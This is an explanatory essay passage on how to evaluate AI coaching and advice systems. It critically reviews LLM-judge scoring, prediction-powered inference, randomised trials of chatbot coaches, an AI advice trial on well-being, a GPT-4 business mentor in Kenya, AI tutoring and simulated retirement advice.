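Google researchers Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest automated evaluations of coaching. For each participant in a study of wearable devices, Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote two 12-week health plans. Both used the person's recorded sleep, steps, heart rate and exercise. One plan also used forecasts of how these measures would change if the person changed habits, summarised as a "health age" in years. The researchers wanted to know whether the forecasts improved the plans.

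Their judge scored 2,613 pairs of plans on 12 criteria, three for each of Kirkpatrick's four levels of evaluation: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. One of the two overall scores weighted the levels at 15%, 30%, 35% and 20%. A plan that averaged 5 for reaction, 4 for learning, 4 for behaviour and 3 for results would get 3.95.

The judge also looked for unsafe advice, invented numbers, a missing medical disclaimer and factual errors. Any major fault of these kinds capped the overall score at 2, so the plan that earned 3.95 would drop to 2 if it told someone with a heart condition to sprint. A safety gate would fail that plan, but with a cap it would still rank above a harmless but useless plan that scored 1.8.

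The researchers sensibly held both plans to 500–700 words, asked for the same layout and shuffled the order. The judge rated each pair three times, and from those ratings the researchers took the median score for each criterion and the most serious safety finding. If a judge missed a fault half the time at random, all three ratings would miss it only 12.5% of the time. More ratings would not help if the judge did not know that the advice was dangerous.

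Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote both plans and also judged them, so any preference for its own style should not have favoured one over the other. The bigger risk is that it misses its own errors. If the model has learned something false about sleep, it may put the error into a plan and then mark the plan as accurate. The researchers compared its scores with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that model comes from the same company and could make the same mistake.

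The judge favoured the plans with forecasts. Five certified coaches compared the plans for 49 participants and also preferred the ones with forecasts, in 71% of 245 comparisons. This agreement supports the judge's overall verdict on which kind of plan reads better. Five clinicians considered almost all plans of both kinds to be within safe limits for exercise.

The clinicians also found a fault that the judge was unlikely to catch. For some people at high risk, the forecasts showed health age falling by four or five years within 12 weeks, which the clinicians considered too optimistic. The researchers had instructed the judge to treat clearly labelled projections as legitimate, not as invented numbers. That instruction prevented false alarms, but it also made the judge less likely to flag implausible projections.

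Nobody followed any of the plans. The criteria for the "results" level included predicted health impact, so a high score there means the judge predicted a benefit based on the text. The coaches' answers about which plan people would stick to were also predictions. Lee and colleagues say trials are needed to establish whether the plans change habits or health.

### Correcting 10,000 ratings with 200

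A developer does not have to choose between a few expert ratings and many automated ones. He can have the judge rate everything, have experts rate a small random sample, and use the sample to measure how far off the judge is. Angelopoulos and colleagues worked out the statistics for this in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

corrected average = judge's average on all conversations + (experts' average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

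Suppose the judge gives 10,000 conversations an average of 4.2 out of 5. On a sample of 200 comparable conversations, the judge's average is 4.1 and the experts' is 3.6. The judge therefore scores about 0.5 too high, and the corrected average is 4.2 − 0.5, or 3.7.

The experts' average of 3.6 was a fair estimate, but their sample happened to be slightly worse than the other conversations. The judge's average score was 4.1 for the sample and 4.2 for the others, so the estimate should move up by 0.1. This correction helps more when the judge's scores follow the experts' more closely from one conversation to the next. Suppose both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. The experts' ratings alone give a 95% margin of error of about ±0.14. If the judge's and experts' scores correlate at 0.82, the correction reduces the margin to about ±0.09, which would otherwise take more than 500 expert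 ratings.

A poor judge makes the estimate worse. If the correlation were only 0.16, the margin would grow to about 0.18, and the developer would do better to ignore the judge. More refined versions of the method avoid this by giving the judge less weight when it is less accurate. With a weight of 0.16, the estimate would rise only from 3.6 to 3.616.

The sample also has to resemble the conversations the developer wants to assess. If experts rate only conversations in which users complained, the gap between their scores and the judge's may be unusually large. The developer needs a new sample for each new version of the coach, because the new version may have different faults that the judge scores too leniently.

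Even with a good sample, the correction applies to the average and not to each conversation. The judge could rate four-fifths of conversations correctly and the rest 2.5 points too high, which also gives an average error of 0.5. If the rest were the ones in which clients mentioned illness or self-harm, subtracting 0.5 from every score would leave the most dangerous conversations rated 2 points too high. The developer would have to sample those conversations separately.

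The method treats the experts' ratings as the truth. If an expert is randomly harsh or lenient, the errors mostly cancel out and only widen the margin of error, but an error that all the experts share does not cancel out. Suppose they all give half a point too much to coaches that sound warm. The true average is 3.2, but the correction still gives 3.7. Rating another million conversations automatically would only make that wrong estimate look more precise.

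The trusted measurements do not have to come from experts. The developer could contact 200 randomly chosen clients three months later, measure their progress towards their goals, and use the weighted version of the method to combine those results with the judge's scores. The method would then estimate clients' progress rather than experts' opinions, but it still could not separate the effect of the coaching from the effects of other events in those three months.

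## Do people coached by AI reach more of their goals?

A developer can ask clients months later how much progress they have made toward their goals. Few randomised trials of AI coaching have done this. Together, they suggest that people with an AI coach may report somewhat more progress than people with no coach. But the results of two of the main trials seem to conflict, and all the trials rely on clients' own ratings.

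### Success multiplied by difficulty

*Comparing artificial intelligence and human coaching goal attainment efficacy* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) used a score that accounts for the difficulty of each goal. Each client named two goals. In every survey, clients rated how far they had achieved each goal, from 0% to 100%, and how difficult it was, from 1 to 7.

goal attainment = average of (success × difficulty) across the client's goals

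Suppose the employee who is thinking of resigning wants to find a new job and to sleep seven hours a night. She rates the job as 60% achieved with a difficulty of 4, and the sleep as 90% achieved with a difficulty of 2. Her score is (0.6 × 4 + 0.9 × 2) ÷ 2, or 2.1. The published averages run from about 25 to 41, apparently because the researchers scored success from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. On that scale, her score would be 21.

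Without weighting by difficulty, a coach could raise clients' scores by steering them towards trivial goals. Multiplying progress by difficulty means that fully achieving a goal of difficulty 1 scores less than achieving 30% of a goal of difficulty 7. But the client also rates the difficulty, and her rating may fall as she makes progress. If the job search goes from 60% at difficulty 4 to 90% at difficulty 2, that part of her score drops from 2.4 to 1.8 even though she is closer to a new job. Using the difficulty rating from the first survey throughout would prevent this.

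Weighting by difficulty does not solve the problem of changing goals. If the employee decides she would rather transfer than leave, her score still depends on whether the researchers count the old goal or the new one.

Self-ratings are also a problem because nobody has defined what counts as 60% completion of a job search. One client might report 60% after sending three applications and another after a second interview. Coaching can also change the standard a client uses. Students who used the chatbot in the Terblanche study rated their attainment slightly lower after a month than at the start, and the researchers suggest that the chatbot had given them a more realistic view of their goals.

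Goal attainment scaling, which Kiresuk and Sherman proposed for mental-health services in 1968, reduces some of these problems. The client and the professional write down in advance what result they expect, scored 0, and what results would be better or worse, scored from +2 to −2. If the expected result is one job offer by September, another person can check whether the client got it.

### Students with human coaches and students with Vici

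Terblanche and colleagues compared two ten-month trials with undergraduates at a British business school. In the first, which began in 2017, students had six monthly sessions with a professional coach over Skype. In the second, which began in 2019, students used Vici, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram. Vici followed a script, asking whether a goal was important and feasible, helping the student plan actions, and later asking about progress. It was not a large language model, so the result is weak evidence of how today's chatbots would do.

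Students in each trial's control group received a fact sheet, named two goals and answered the same surveys, but had no coach. The table shows the average goal attainment scores.

| Group | Start | After six months | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coach | 27.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Controls in that trial | 26.0 | 33.5 | 37.7 |
| Vici | 26.1 | 39.4 | 41.1 |
| Controls in that trial | 27.2 | 34.6 | 35.0 |

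Terblanche and colleagues conclude that Vici was as effective as the human coaches by the end, citing almost identical values of partial eta squared (0.265 for human coaching and 0.269 for Vici). Here, partial eta squared is the share of the variation in students' scores over time that their group's average trend explains, after excluding stable differences between students. These two values compare coached students' scores with their own earlier scores, not with those of the control groups, which also improved (0.16 and 0.11). Partial eta squared for the difference between the four groups' trends was much smaller, at 0.023.

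The averages in the table allow a more direct comparison. After six months, the students with human coaches led their controls by a standardised effect size (d) of about 0.53, and those with Vici led theirs by about 0.30. In the final survey, three months later, the order had reversed, with 0.21 for human coaching and 0.37 for Vici. But by then the human coaching had stopped, while students could still use Vici.

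Vici's lead is also less certain than Terblanche and colleagues suggest. They report that it was statistically significant at six months after correcting for multiple comparisons. In a simple test on the published averages, it falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level even without that correction. The lead at nine months is significant in the uncorrected test, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.69.

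The two trials recruited different people two years apart, so students were not randomly assigned between a human coach and Vici. The second trial also continued into the first months of the pandemic, which affected both of its groups but makes the comparison between the two trials less reliable.

### One trial, two papers

*Coaching at Scale* (Terblanche, Molyn and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Vici with 75 users and 94 controls. It found an effect on goal attainment but not on the other outcomes. This is almost certainly the trial already described, rather than a second success for the chatbot. In both papers, the researchers assigned 134 business students to Vici and 134 to the control group, and kept 75 Vici users in the analysis. The statistics comparing frequent with infrequent users are also identical to two decimal places.

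The comparison with human coaches includes only 73 controls, and its averages differ slightly from those in *Coaching at Scale*. *Coaching at Scale* reports a final effect of 0.60, but its published averages imply about 0.49, and those in the other paper imply 0.37. Treating the papers as two trials would count the same evidence twice, and using only the highest figure would exaggerate the benefit.

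Students who used Vici more often also improved more. This may mean extra sessions help, but students who were doing well may have been happier to report their progress to a chatbot.

A larger problem is that both papers exclude students who dropped out. After a month, 97 of the 134 students assigned to Vici had used it and answered the survey, while 121 of the 134 controls had answered it. The students who stayed may have been more persistent than those who left. Even if the estimate for those who stayed is accurate, it overstates what a university would gain by offering Vici to everyone. If the 59 who left gained nothing from it, an effect of 0.37 among the other 75 would average about 0.2 across all 134.

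### Human coaches against a chatbot in 2024

*A randomised controlled comparison of the effectiveness of human and AI chatbot* (de Haan, Terblanche and Nowack, 2026) compared human and AI coaching with the same control group. The researchers recruited 114 managers, nearly all from one multinational education company, and randomly divided them into three groups of 37 to 39. In May 2024, one group had four weekly one-hour video sessions with experienced coaches. A second was asked to use a chatbot on WhatsApp for an hour each week. The third, the control group, waited until June for a human coach.

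The chatbot followed a script that kept the conversation on goals and reflection, while a language model wrote questions and summaries based on what the client had said. This made the chatbot more flexible than Vici but more constrained than a general chatbot.

At the end of May, all the managers rated their success on two goals. The table shows each coached group's advantage over the controls (d), first for everyone assigned to the group and then without those who made little or no use of the coaching.

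| Managers included | Goal | Human coach | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned | First | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Everyone assigned | Second | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Those who used the coaching | First | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Those who used the coaching | Second | 0.83 | 0.25 |

The human coaches probably did better than the chatbot, though the gap could be small. Based on the published averages, they were ahead by about 0.4 on the first goal and 0.5 on the second, with a margin of error of about 0.45. This direct comparison is needed because the human coaches' results being statistically significant, and the chatbot's not, doesn't prove that the human coaches were better.

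Many managers did not want the chatbot. Fifteen people did not complete the coaching as planned, and twelve of them were in the chatbot group. Four of those twelve asked for a human coach instead. The other three of the fifteen were one person in the human-coaching group and two controls who did not take up their coaching in June.

The researchers reminded people until they answered, so they had survey results even from those who never used the coaching. This is a strength of the trial because it let them analyse everyone in the group to which they had been assigned (intention-to-treat analysis). That analysis measures the effect of offering a chatbot to staff, which is what an employer wants to know. Dropping non-users would not measure this effect, and it would undo the benefit of random assignment, because the 25 managers who used the chatbot may have been keener than the 12 who did not.

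The trial by De Haan and colleagues is too small to establish that dropout did not affect the results. They conclude that it didn't, because the same findings were significant after they removed the non-users. But removing them also raised the chatbot's estimated effect on the first goal from 0.20 to 0.42. With so few people, that increase could reflect chance, a benefit to those who used the chatbot, or a difference in motivation between users and non-users.

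### What the line managers saw

Participants in the trial could also agree to have their own line managers rate their success on the same goals, and 71% did. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.18 for the first goal and 0.29 for the second, so participants' own ratings only weakly predicted their managers' ratings.

One reason may be that both ratings are unreliable. Random errors lower a correlation, and a standard correction estimates what it would be without them:

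corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

If each rating had a reliability of 0.6, the correlations would rise to 0.30 and 0.48. Even then, clients and line managers would disagree a good deal about who had succeeded.

The best rater depends on the goal, and it isn't always the line manager. If someone wants to feel less anxious before presentations, her boss may see no change in a month even if she feels much better. But if her goal is to delegate, she may believe she now does it well while her team is still waiting for decisions. The need for permission also limits the sample, because people may hide their most personal goals from their bosses. The employee with the resignation letter, for example, would be unlikely to ask her manager to rate her progress towards leaving.

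The main comparisons between groups use only participants' own ratings, so they are biased if one group exaggerated its success more than another. This may have happened. Participants may have felt grateful to the human coaches, who volunteered several hours of their time, and some wrote to thank the lead researcher for the match. If gratitude added five percentage points to the human-coached group's ratings of success on the first goal, the effect without it would be about 0.43 instead of 0.63. Participants in the chatbot group might have rated their success too low if they felt they had been given second best. A trial would be much more convincing if its goals had results that could be checked and its raters did not know who had been coached.

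### How many people a trial needs

The 2022 papers report that a chatbot works, but the 2026 paper reports no significant effect on goals. Before explaining the difference, we should check whether the 2026 trial could have detected the effect.

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With n people in each of two groups, random variation gives the estimated d a standard error of about √(2/n). An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level. For an 80% chance of passing that line, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

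people needed per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

| True effect (d) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 32 |
| 0.37 | 115 |
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 |

De Haan and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.70, based on earlier trials of human coaching, and calculated that they needed 34 people per group. That assumption was reasonable for the human coaches, but the researchers expected the chatbot to have a smaller effect. If the chatbot's true effect was 0.2, the trial had about a 14% chance of detecting it. Even if the chatbot was as effective as Vici, with a d of 0.37, the trial would have missed the effect nearly two times in three.

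Dropout further increases the number of participants a trial needs. If 43% leave, the pooled figure that Loughnane and colleagues cite for digital health programmes, a trial has to start with nearly 690 people per group to finish with 390. Non-use has a similar effect, even when everyone stays in the analysis. If a coach improves progress by 0.3 among those who use it but a third never do, the average effect is 0.2, and the trial needs 390 people per group instead of 175.

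The trials may not conflict. The 95% range for the chatbot's effect on the first goal in the 2024 trial is about −0.25 to 0.65, which includes every estimate for Vici. The 2022 analyses also left out students who quit, whereas the 2024 analysis counted managers who never used the chatbot. If we include the students who quit and assume they gained nothing, the two estimates are almost the same.

### Other explanations for the difference

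Low statistical power is enough to explain the results, but other differences between the trials could also matter. The choice of control groups probably doesn't explain the results. Managers on the waiting list may have put off work on their goals until their coach arrived in June, which would have made the chatbot look better. Students in the control groups had no such reason to wait, because they knew that no coach was coming, and the monthly surveys kept reminding them of their goals.

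Duration is a more plausible explanation. Vici's users did better than their controls only in the fourth month, and the trial with managers measured results after one month. But the human coaches had a clear effect within that month, in four sessions. Managers who had the chatbot opened it 4.79 times on average, for about 18 minutes instead of the requested hour. A chatbot that works mainly by checking on progress may need longer before it has a measurable benefit.

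De Haan and colleagues also suggest that busy executives are less willing than students to use AI support. That could explain why the twelve people barely used the chatbot, but so could disappointment, since the company had advertised free coaching by experienced coaches and a third of the volunteers got a chatbot. The researchers cite an experiment by Barger in which clients who thought a disguised human coach was an AI formed about as strong a working alliance as other clients did. This is weak evidence against disappointment as the explanation, because Barger left progress on goals to a separate study.

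The chatbots also differed in design, as Vici followed a script and the other used generative AI. Vici's rigid routine may have helped, because it always included asking about progress and keeping a record, while a more flexible coach can stray from such a routine. Only a trial that randomly assigns similar people to both designs could separate the effect of design from the other differences.

### A newer model against a written questionnaire

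*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné, 2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in Britain and the United States to one of three ways of setting goals for the next month. One group talked for about 22 minutes to "Leon", an AI career coach that ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Another answered written questions on much the same topics, and the third only typed in its goals. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress from 1 to 7.

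Average progress was 3.45 with Leon, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with neither. Leon's advantage over no support was significant (d = 0.33). Its advantage over the questionnaire was only d = 0.08, with a 95% range from about −0.19 to 0.35. Most of the benefit may therefore come from spending twenty minutes thinking about one's goals, which people can do without AI. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take about 2,450 people per group.

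Right after the session, participants were noticeably more willing to recommend Leon than the questionnaire (d = 0.52). An employer who judged the two by satisfaction would confidently choose Leon, although the difference in progress could easily be zero.

Schimpf and colleagues argue that Leon's added value comes from making people feel accountable. Compared with the questionnaire, Leon raised that feeling by 0.51 points on a 7-point scale, and each extra point went with 0.29 points more progress. Multiplying the two gives 0.15 points of progress through accountability. Random assignment supports the claim that Leon made people feel more accountable, but it doesn't show that feeling accountable led to more progress, because people who felt accountable may have been more motivated anyway. The preprint's title therefore claims more than the comparison with the questionnaire can support.

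The groups also set different kinds of goals. About 40% of the goals set with Leon had nothing to do with careers, compared with 11% with the questionnaire and 13% with no support. Leon's goals were much more specific, too. Someone who plans to "network more" can report progress after one chat, while someone who plans to contact five people by Friday knows that contacting two falls short. The same rating may therefore reflect more actual progress in Leon's group, so the trial may understate Leon's benefit.

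The analysis included only 323 of the 517 participants. Another 53 people assigned to the questionnaire quit during the first session, probably because the app made them spend at least twenty minutes on it. Those who remained may have been unusually patient, which could have made the questionnaire look better.

*Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) tested which features of a chatbot help people set better goals, comparing five chatbots in an experiment with 543 people. Step-by-step guidance and personal feedback led to better goals and plans, but suggestions from the model did not help. None of the features made people more committed to their goals or more determined to act, and the experiment did not track whether people reached them.

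The three trials that measured progress cover different generations of technology.

| Trial | AI coach | Clients | Measured after | Effect against no coaching (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terblanche and colleagues | Scripted chatbot, 2019–2020 | Students | About ten months | 0.37 (from published averages) |
| De Haan and colleagues | Script with generative AI, May 2024 | Managers | One month | 0.20 and 0.22, not significant |
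| Schimpf and colleagues | Claude Sonnet, preprint of March 2026 | Employed adults | Two weeks | 0.33 |

The trials differ too much in clients, measures and length for their similar effects to show that AI coaches have failed to improve since 2019. The table also has no results for people who take their goals to an ordinary chatbot over several months. The only trial with a long follow-up used the oldest technology, and the one with the newest model tested a single conversation.

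### When the seller runs the comparison

*Comparative evaluation of an AI-powered life coach against traditional coaching methods* (Brown, Orozco and Lloyd, 2025) reports that an AI life coach called 1440 significantly outperformed human coaching. Brown and Lloyd work at Share Ventures, which developed 1440. The abstract lists goal achievement among the measures, but the study did not track any client's goals.

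Instead, it paid 180 people $10 each to judge a coaching session as onlookers. Some watched a video or read a transcript of a highly qualified coach working with a client. Others read a conversation in which an AI system coached a member of the company's staff, who played that client. The onlookers scored qualities such as empathy and "effectiveness in guiding the client towards their goals".

Readers scored 1440 higher than the transcript of the human coach on all seven qualities, and the difference was significant on six. When onlookers watched the human coach on video, 1440 scored significantly higher on only two. The study used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. Its only example of human coaching was one session with one coach. The employee playing the client could have helped 1440, even unintentionally, by giving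 clearer answers than a real client would.

A company that tests its own product chooses what to compare it with, which questions to ask and often whether to publish, and each choice can favour the product. A financial interest does not make a result false, though. Terblanche has a commercial interest in the chatbot that managers used in a 2024 trial, and the trial found no significant benefit for their goals. A company's evidence would be stronger if outside researchers ran the trial, registered the main outcome in advance, and followed real clients for long enough to see whether they reached goals such as getting a new job.

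## Does AI advice improve people's lives, learning or income?

The employee could reach her goal of a new job by September and still be no better off, because she might dislike it more than the old one. Some researchers have therefore measured broader or later results than goal attainment, such as well-being, business profits and exam marks. Most of the systems they tested give advice or teach, and do little coaching in the strict sense, but trials of AI coaches face the same measurement problems.

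### Twenty minutes with GPT-4o

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, with 2,302 participants who broadly resembled the UK's adult population. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Participants in eight groups each discussed a problem from their chosen area with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while those in the control group talked to the model about a hobby or interest.

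The eight advice groups covered every combination of three settings. The model's instructions either emphasised safety or barely mentioned it. The model was told to give either specific steps or general advice. It started with either the participant's background and questionnaire answers or no information about them.

A second model screened GPT-4o's messages and had it rewrite any that looked harmful. When the researchers later reviewed the flagged messages, they judged 0.09% of all messages to be potentially harmful. Without the screen, 22 participants would have seen at least one of these. Ordinary chatbots don't have this screen, so the trial doesn't show that they are equally safe. The professionals whose ratings trained the screen often disagreed about how harmful a reply was (κ between 0.11 and 0.35, depending on the subject).

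About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those in the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose chatbot had made suggestions about hobbies. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%, but the other two settings made no detectable difference. Participants followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. These answers are self-reported, and some participants may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers hoped they had.

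The researchers combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood, social life and work into one well-being score. They report that the conversations briefly raised participants' well-being above its earlier level. Right after the conversation, however, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group. The abstract's statement that advice "temporarily reduced well-being" refers to this difference. After two to three weeks, the increase had faded and the advice groups scored 0.02 lower than the control group (95% range −0.07 to 0.04).

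Personalised advice led to slightly higher well-being (by 0.05) at the follow-up than advice without personal information, but it did no better than a chat about hobbies. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not. This was equally true of advice about hobbies, so the difference may reflect the kind of person who follows advice.

The trial also measured how many individuals got worse. In each group, roughly 6% to 8% of participants moved into the range that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms. The rates were about the same in the control group, which had talked about hobbies, so the advice probably did not cause many of these cases.

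Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the study doesn't show how people would have felt after three weeks without talking to one.

### Is well-being a fair test of one conversation?

A broad measure has advantages because most clients hope advice will make their lives better, and advice that solves one problem can create another. If the employee resigns, she may sleep better but worry about rent, which a questionnaire about only her manager would not detect.

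But 20 minutes of advice about one problem can hardly change a score covering a person's whole life. Suppose the advice improves the employee's sleep by a standardised effect size (d) of 0.2, and sleep makes up a tenth of the overall score. The score would rise by only 0.02 or 0.03 of a standard deviation, too little for even this large trial to reliably distinguish from zero. Three weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. A participant who followed excellent advice about changing careers might still be waiting for an interview. Good advice can also make people feel worse at first, for instance if it leads them to see a doctor about a symptom they had ignored.

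These objections do not account for the whole result. The researchers also asked participants a narrower question, "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" People who received advice about personal problems answered no more favourably than people who received advice about hobbies. The comparison is imperfect, because good advice about a hobby can also make someone feel better. Still, if the advice had solved many painful problems, we would expect at least a small difference.

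The trial is therefore good evidence that, three weeks later, a single conversation with GPT-4o does not leave people noticeably happier than a chat about hobbies does. It is much weaker evidence about whether the advice solved their problems. A fairer trial would measure both well-being and progress on the problem each person brought, as trials of goal attainment do, and would follow people long enough to see how the problem turned out.

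### A business mentor on WhatsApp

How often people follow advice doesn't show whether it helps them. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI advice by measuring business performance. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, from chicken farms to internet cafés, and randomly gave half free access to a GPT-4 mentor on WhatsApp. The mentor answered each question with three to five practical suggestions, and the owner could type a number to hear more about one of them. The other half received written business guides, which owners in earlier studies had rarely used.

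In four surveys over about two months, owners reported their revenue and profits, and the researchers combined these into one measure of performance. The mentor had no significant effect on average (0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.16).

The researchers then looked separately at businesses that had performed below and above the median before the trial. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the mentor made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse, while the stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%". The loss among weaker businesses was clearly statistically significant, but the paper says "may" about the gain among stronger ones because it fell just short of the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.07).

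The stronger and weaker performers asked similar numbers of questions on similar topics and received similar advice. Otis and colleagues trained a model to predict from the mentor's answers whether an owner was a stronger or weaker performer, and it did no better than chance. The difference between the groups seems to have come from which suggestions the owners acted on. Owners received about two dozen suggestions on average, some much better than others.

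Otis and colleagues report in the published appendix that 41% of weaker owners in the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when they described recent changes to their business. The figure was about 12 percentage points higher among weaker owners with the mentor. Lower prices reduce profits unless they bring in enough new customers. Stronger owners more often described changes that fitted their own business, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café. This explanation for the difference in performance comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote, so it is less certain than the difference itself.

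If this explanation is right, it is a serious problem for anyone who judges coaching by reading transcripts, because a transcript contains all the advice but doesn't show which suggestions the client chose. An expert or an LLM judge could have given both groups' conversations the same marks, even though one group lost money and the other probably gained.

David Holtz, one of the researchers, concludes in an article from Columbia Business School that people need some expertise of their own to benefit from AI advice. A developer could also change the mentor so that it offers fewer suggestions, or asks what a discount would do to the owner's margin before recommending one. The trial did not test such a version, so we don't know whether it would protect weaker businesses.

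### What an average hides

An average effect is the sum of the effects on different groups, each weighted by the group's share of the people in the trial:

average effect = share of group A × effect on A + share of group B × effect on B

If half the businesses lose 10% and half gain 15%, the average is a gain of 2.5%. A reader who saw only that figure would probably call the mentor harmless. If a charity offered the mentor mainly to struggling businesses, so that 80% of its users were in the group that loses 10%, the average would become a loss of 5%.

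Averages in money can hide even more. Suppose the weaker half of businesses earn 10,000 shillings a month each and the stronger half earn 30,000. If the weaker ones lose 1,000 each and the stronger ones gain 4,500, average profit rises by 1,750 shillings, or almost 9%, although half of the owners are poorer.

Similarly, a coach for employees that encourages people to leave bad jobs might help those with a year's savings and harm those with two months' savings. The average effect would depend on how many of each took part, so an evaluator who cares about the people with less savings has to measure the effect on them separately.

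Looking at groups separately can produce differences that are due to chance. If a coach affects everyone equally and a researcher splits the participants in 20 unrelated ways, there is about a 64% chance that at least one split shows a significant difference. Otis and colleagues reduced this risk by naming three splits before they saw the results: past performance, gender and use of ChatGPT. The coach's effect differed significantly only by past performance, and that difference remained significant after they corrected for testing three splits (p = 0.03).

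Trials also need far more people to detect differences between groups of clients. Detecting an average effect of 0.2 takes about 390 people per trial group, and detecting a difference of 0.2 between the effects on two equal halves of the clients takes about four times as many. None of the goal-attainment trials of AI coaching was anywhere near that size, so they could have missed large differences between clients.

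### Marks with the tool and marks without it

The help a person receives is also different from the ability she gains, and her performance while using the tool mostly measures the help. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) measured both in an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. According to PsyPost, the students were in about fifty classrooms and spent four 90-minute sessions on mathematics.

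The control group practised with only textbooks and notes. A second group could also use GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. Afterwards, all the students took a test without AI. In the table, the control group's marks equal 100.

| Group | Practice problems, with the tool | Test, without the tool |
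|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 100 |
| GPT Base | 148 | 83 |
| GPT Tutor | 227 | About 100 |

Both tools greatly raised practice marks, but students who had used GPT Base did 17% worse on the test than students who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues attribute this to students using the tool as a "crutch" during practice. GPT Tutor largely prevented the loss, but KQED reports that its users only matched the control group on the test, even though their practice marks were more than twice as high.

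The experiment suggests two separate measures for a coach:

help received = performance with the coach − performance of similar people without it

ability gained = later performance alone − later performance alone of similar people who never had the coach

For the employee, the first might compare how well similar employees with and without a coach decide whether to resign. The second might compare the two groups' scores on the written decision exercise. A coach that always proposes a sensible plan could score well on the first and badly on the second.

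How much the second score matters depends on the target. Students do practice problems in order to learn, so high marks without learning don't help them. The employee has a real decision to make, and she may reasonably care more about getting a good plan than about learning to plan. But only a test without the coach can support a claim that it makes clients better at deciding for themselves.

### A lifetime of following financial advice

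The quality of advice about retirement saving may not become clear for forty years, which is too long for a trial, so Taha Choukhmane, Tim de Silva and their colleagues simulated those years. According to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), they asked 1,000 people to write three messages to an AI adviser: one describing their situation, one asking how much to save and spend, and one asking how to invest.

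The researchers then simulated people from age 22 to 90 who earn, invest, pay taxes and sometimes lose their jobs. At each stage, they sent ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash a message from a real person in a similar situation, converted the answer into a financial decision, and calculated what happened next.

When they followed the advice, the virtual people behaved more in line with standard economic models than real people usually do. They saved during their working years, invested in diversified stock funds and held fewer stocks after 45. Many retired with more than $1 million. The advice was weaker after a sudden loss of income, and it led retirees to spend their savings too slowly.

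Advice given to people with little financial knowledge led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than advice given to people with more, even when income and investment returns were the same. Everyone in this comparison follows the advice they get, so the gap comes from the questions they asked. In Kenya, owners who asked similar questions chose different suggestions. A real client with little financial knowledge could lose both by asking worse questions and by choosing worse suggestions.

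Unlike a trial, a simulation can show how the same person would fare with different advice. Researchers can put a virtual person through the same redundancies and market crashes twice, changing only the advice, and compare the two lives. But the comparison measures the quality of the advice only if the model accurately represents what people want, how the economy behaves and how people respond to advice.

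An economist usually represents what people want with a utility function, written u, which gives the value of spending a certain amount in a year. In a standard model, the best plan is the one with the highest expected total over a lifetime:

value of a plan = expected sum of δᵗ × u(spending in year t)

Here δ is a number, usually a little below 1, that measures how much a person cares about later years compared with earlier ones. The choice of u can change which plan an adviser should recommend. Suppose a safe plan provides $75,000 a year in retirement, while a risky one has equal chances of providing $50,000 or $110,000. If u is the square root of spending, the risky plan is worth the same as a guaranteed $77,100 a year, so it is better than the safe plan. If u is the logarithm of spending, which represents someone who dislikes risk more, the risky plan is worth $74,200 and the safe plan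 is better.

More wealth is not always a sign of better advice. Advice given in response to messages written by women led to nearly $60,000 less wealth than advice given to men, mainly because the models recommended fewer stocks. About two-thirds of the gap came from how the messages were written, and the rest came from the models recommending fewer stocks when the same message was labeled as a woman's. Some of the difference could be good advice if women on average prefer less risk, but it is a costly bias if they don't, and the wealth figures don't show which is true.

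The model's assumptions about wages, investment returns, taxes and lifespans also have to hold for nearly seventy years. Its least realistic assumption is probably that people do what the AI recommends. Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, notes that about 40% of the people who wrote the messages had savings of less than $10,000. The difference between their savings and those of the virtual millionaires doesn't measure the effect of the AI's advice, because real people would sometimes ignore even a perfect financial plan, or spend the money on a sick parent. De Silva told Blumberg that he wants to study how people put the advice into practice.

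Economists agree at least partly on how saving and investing affect later spending, but no comparable model exists for how a quarrel with a manager affects a career. If a developer invented such a model and simulated the employee's next ten years, the result would mostly reflect the developer's assumptions about which careers go well.

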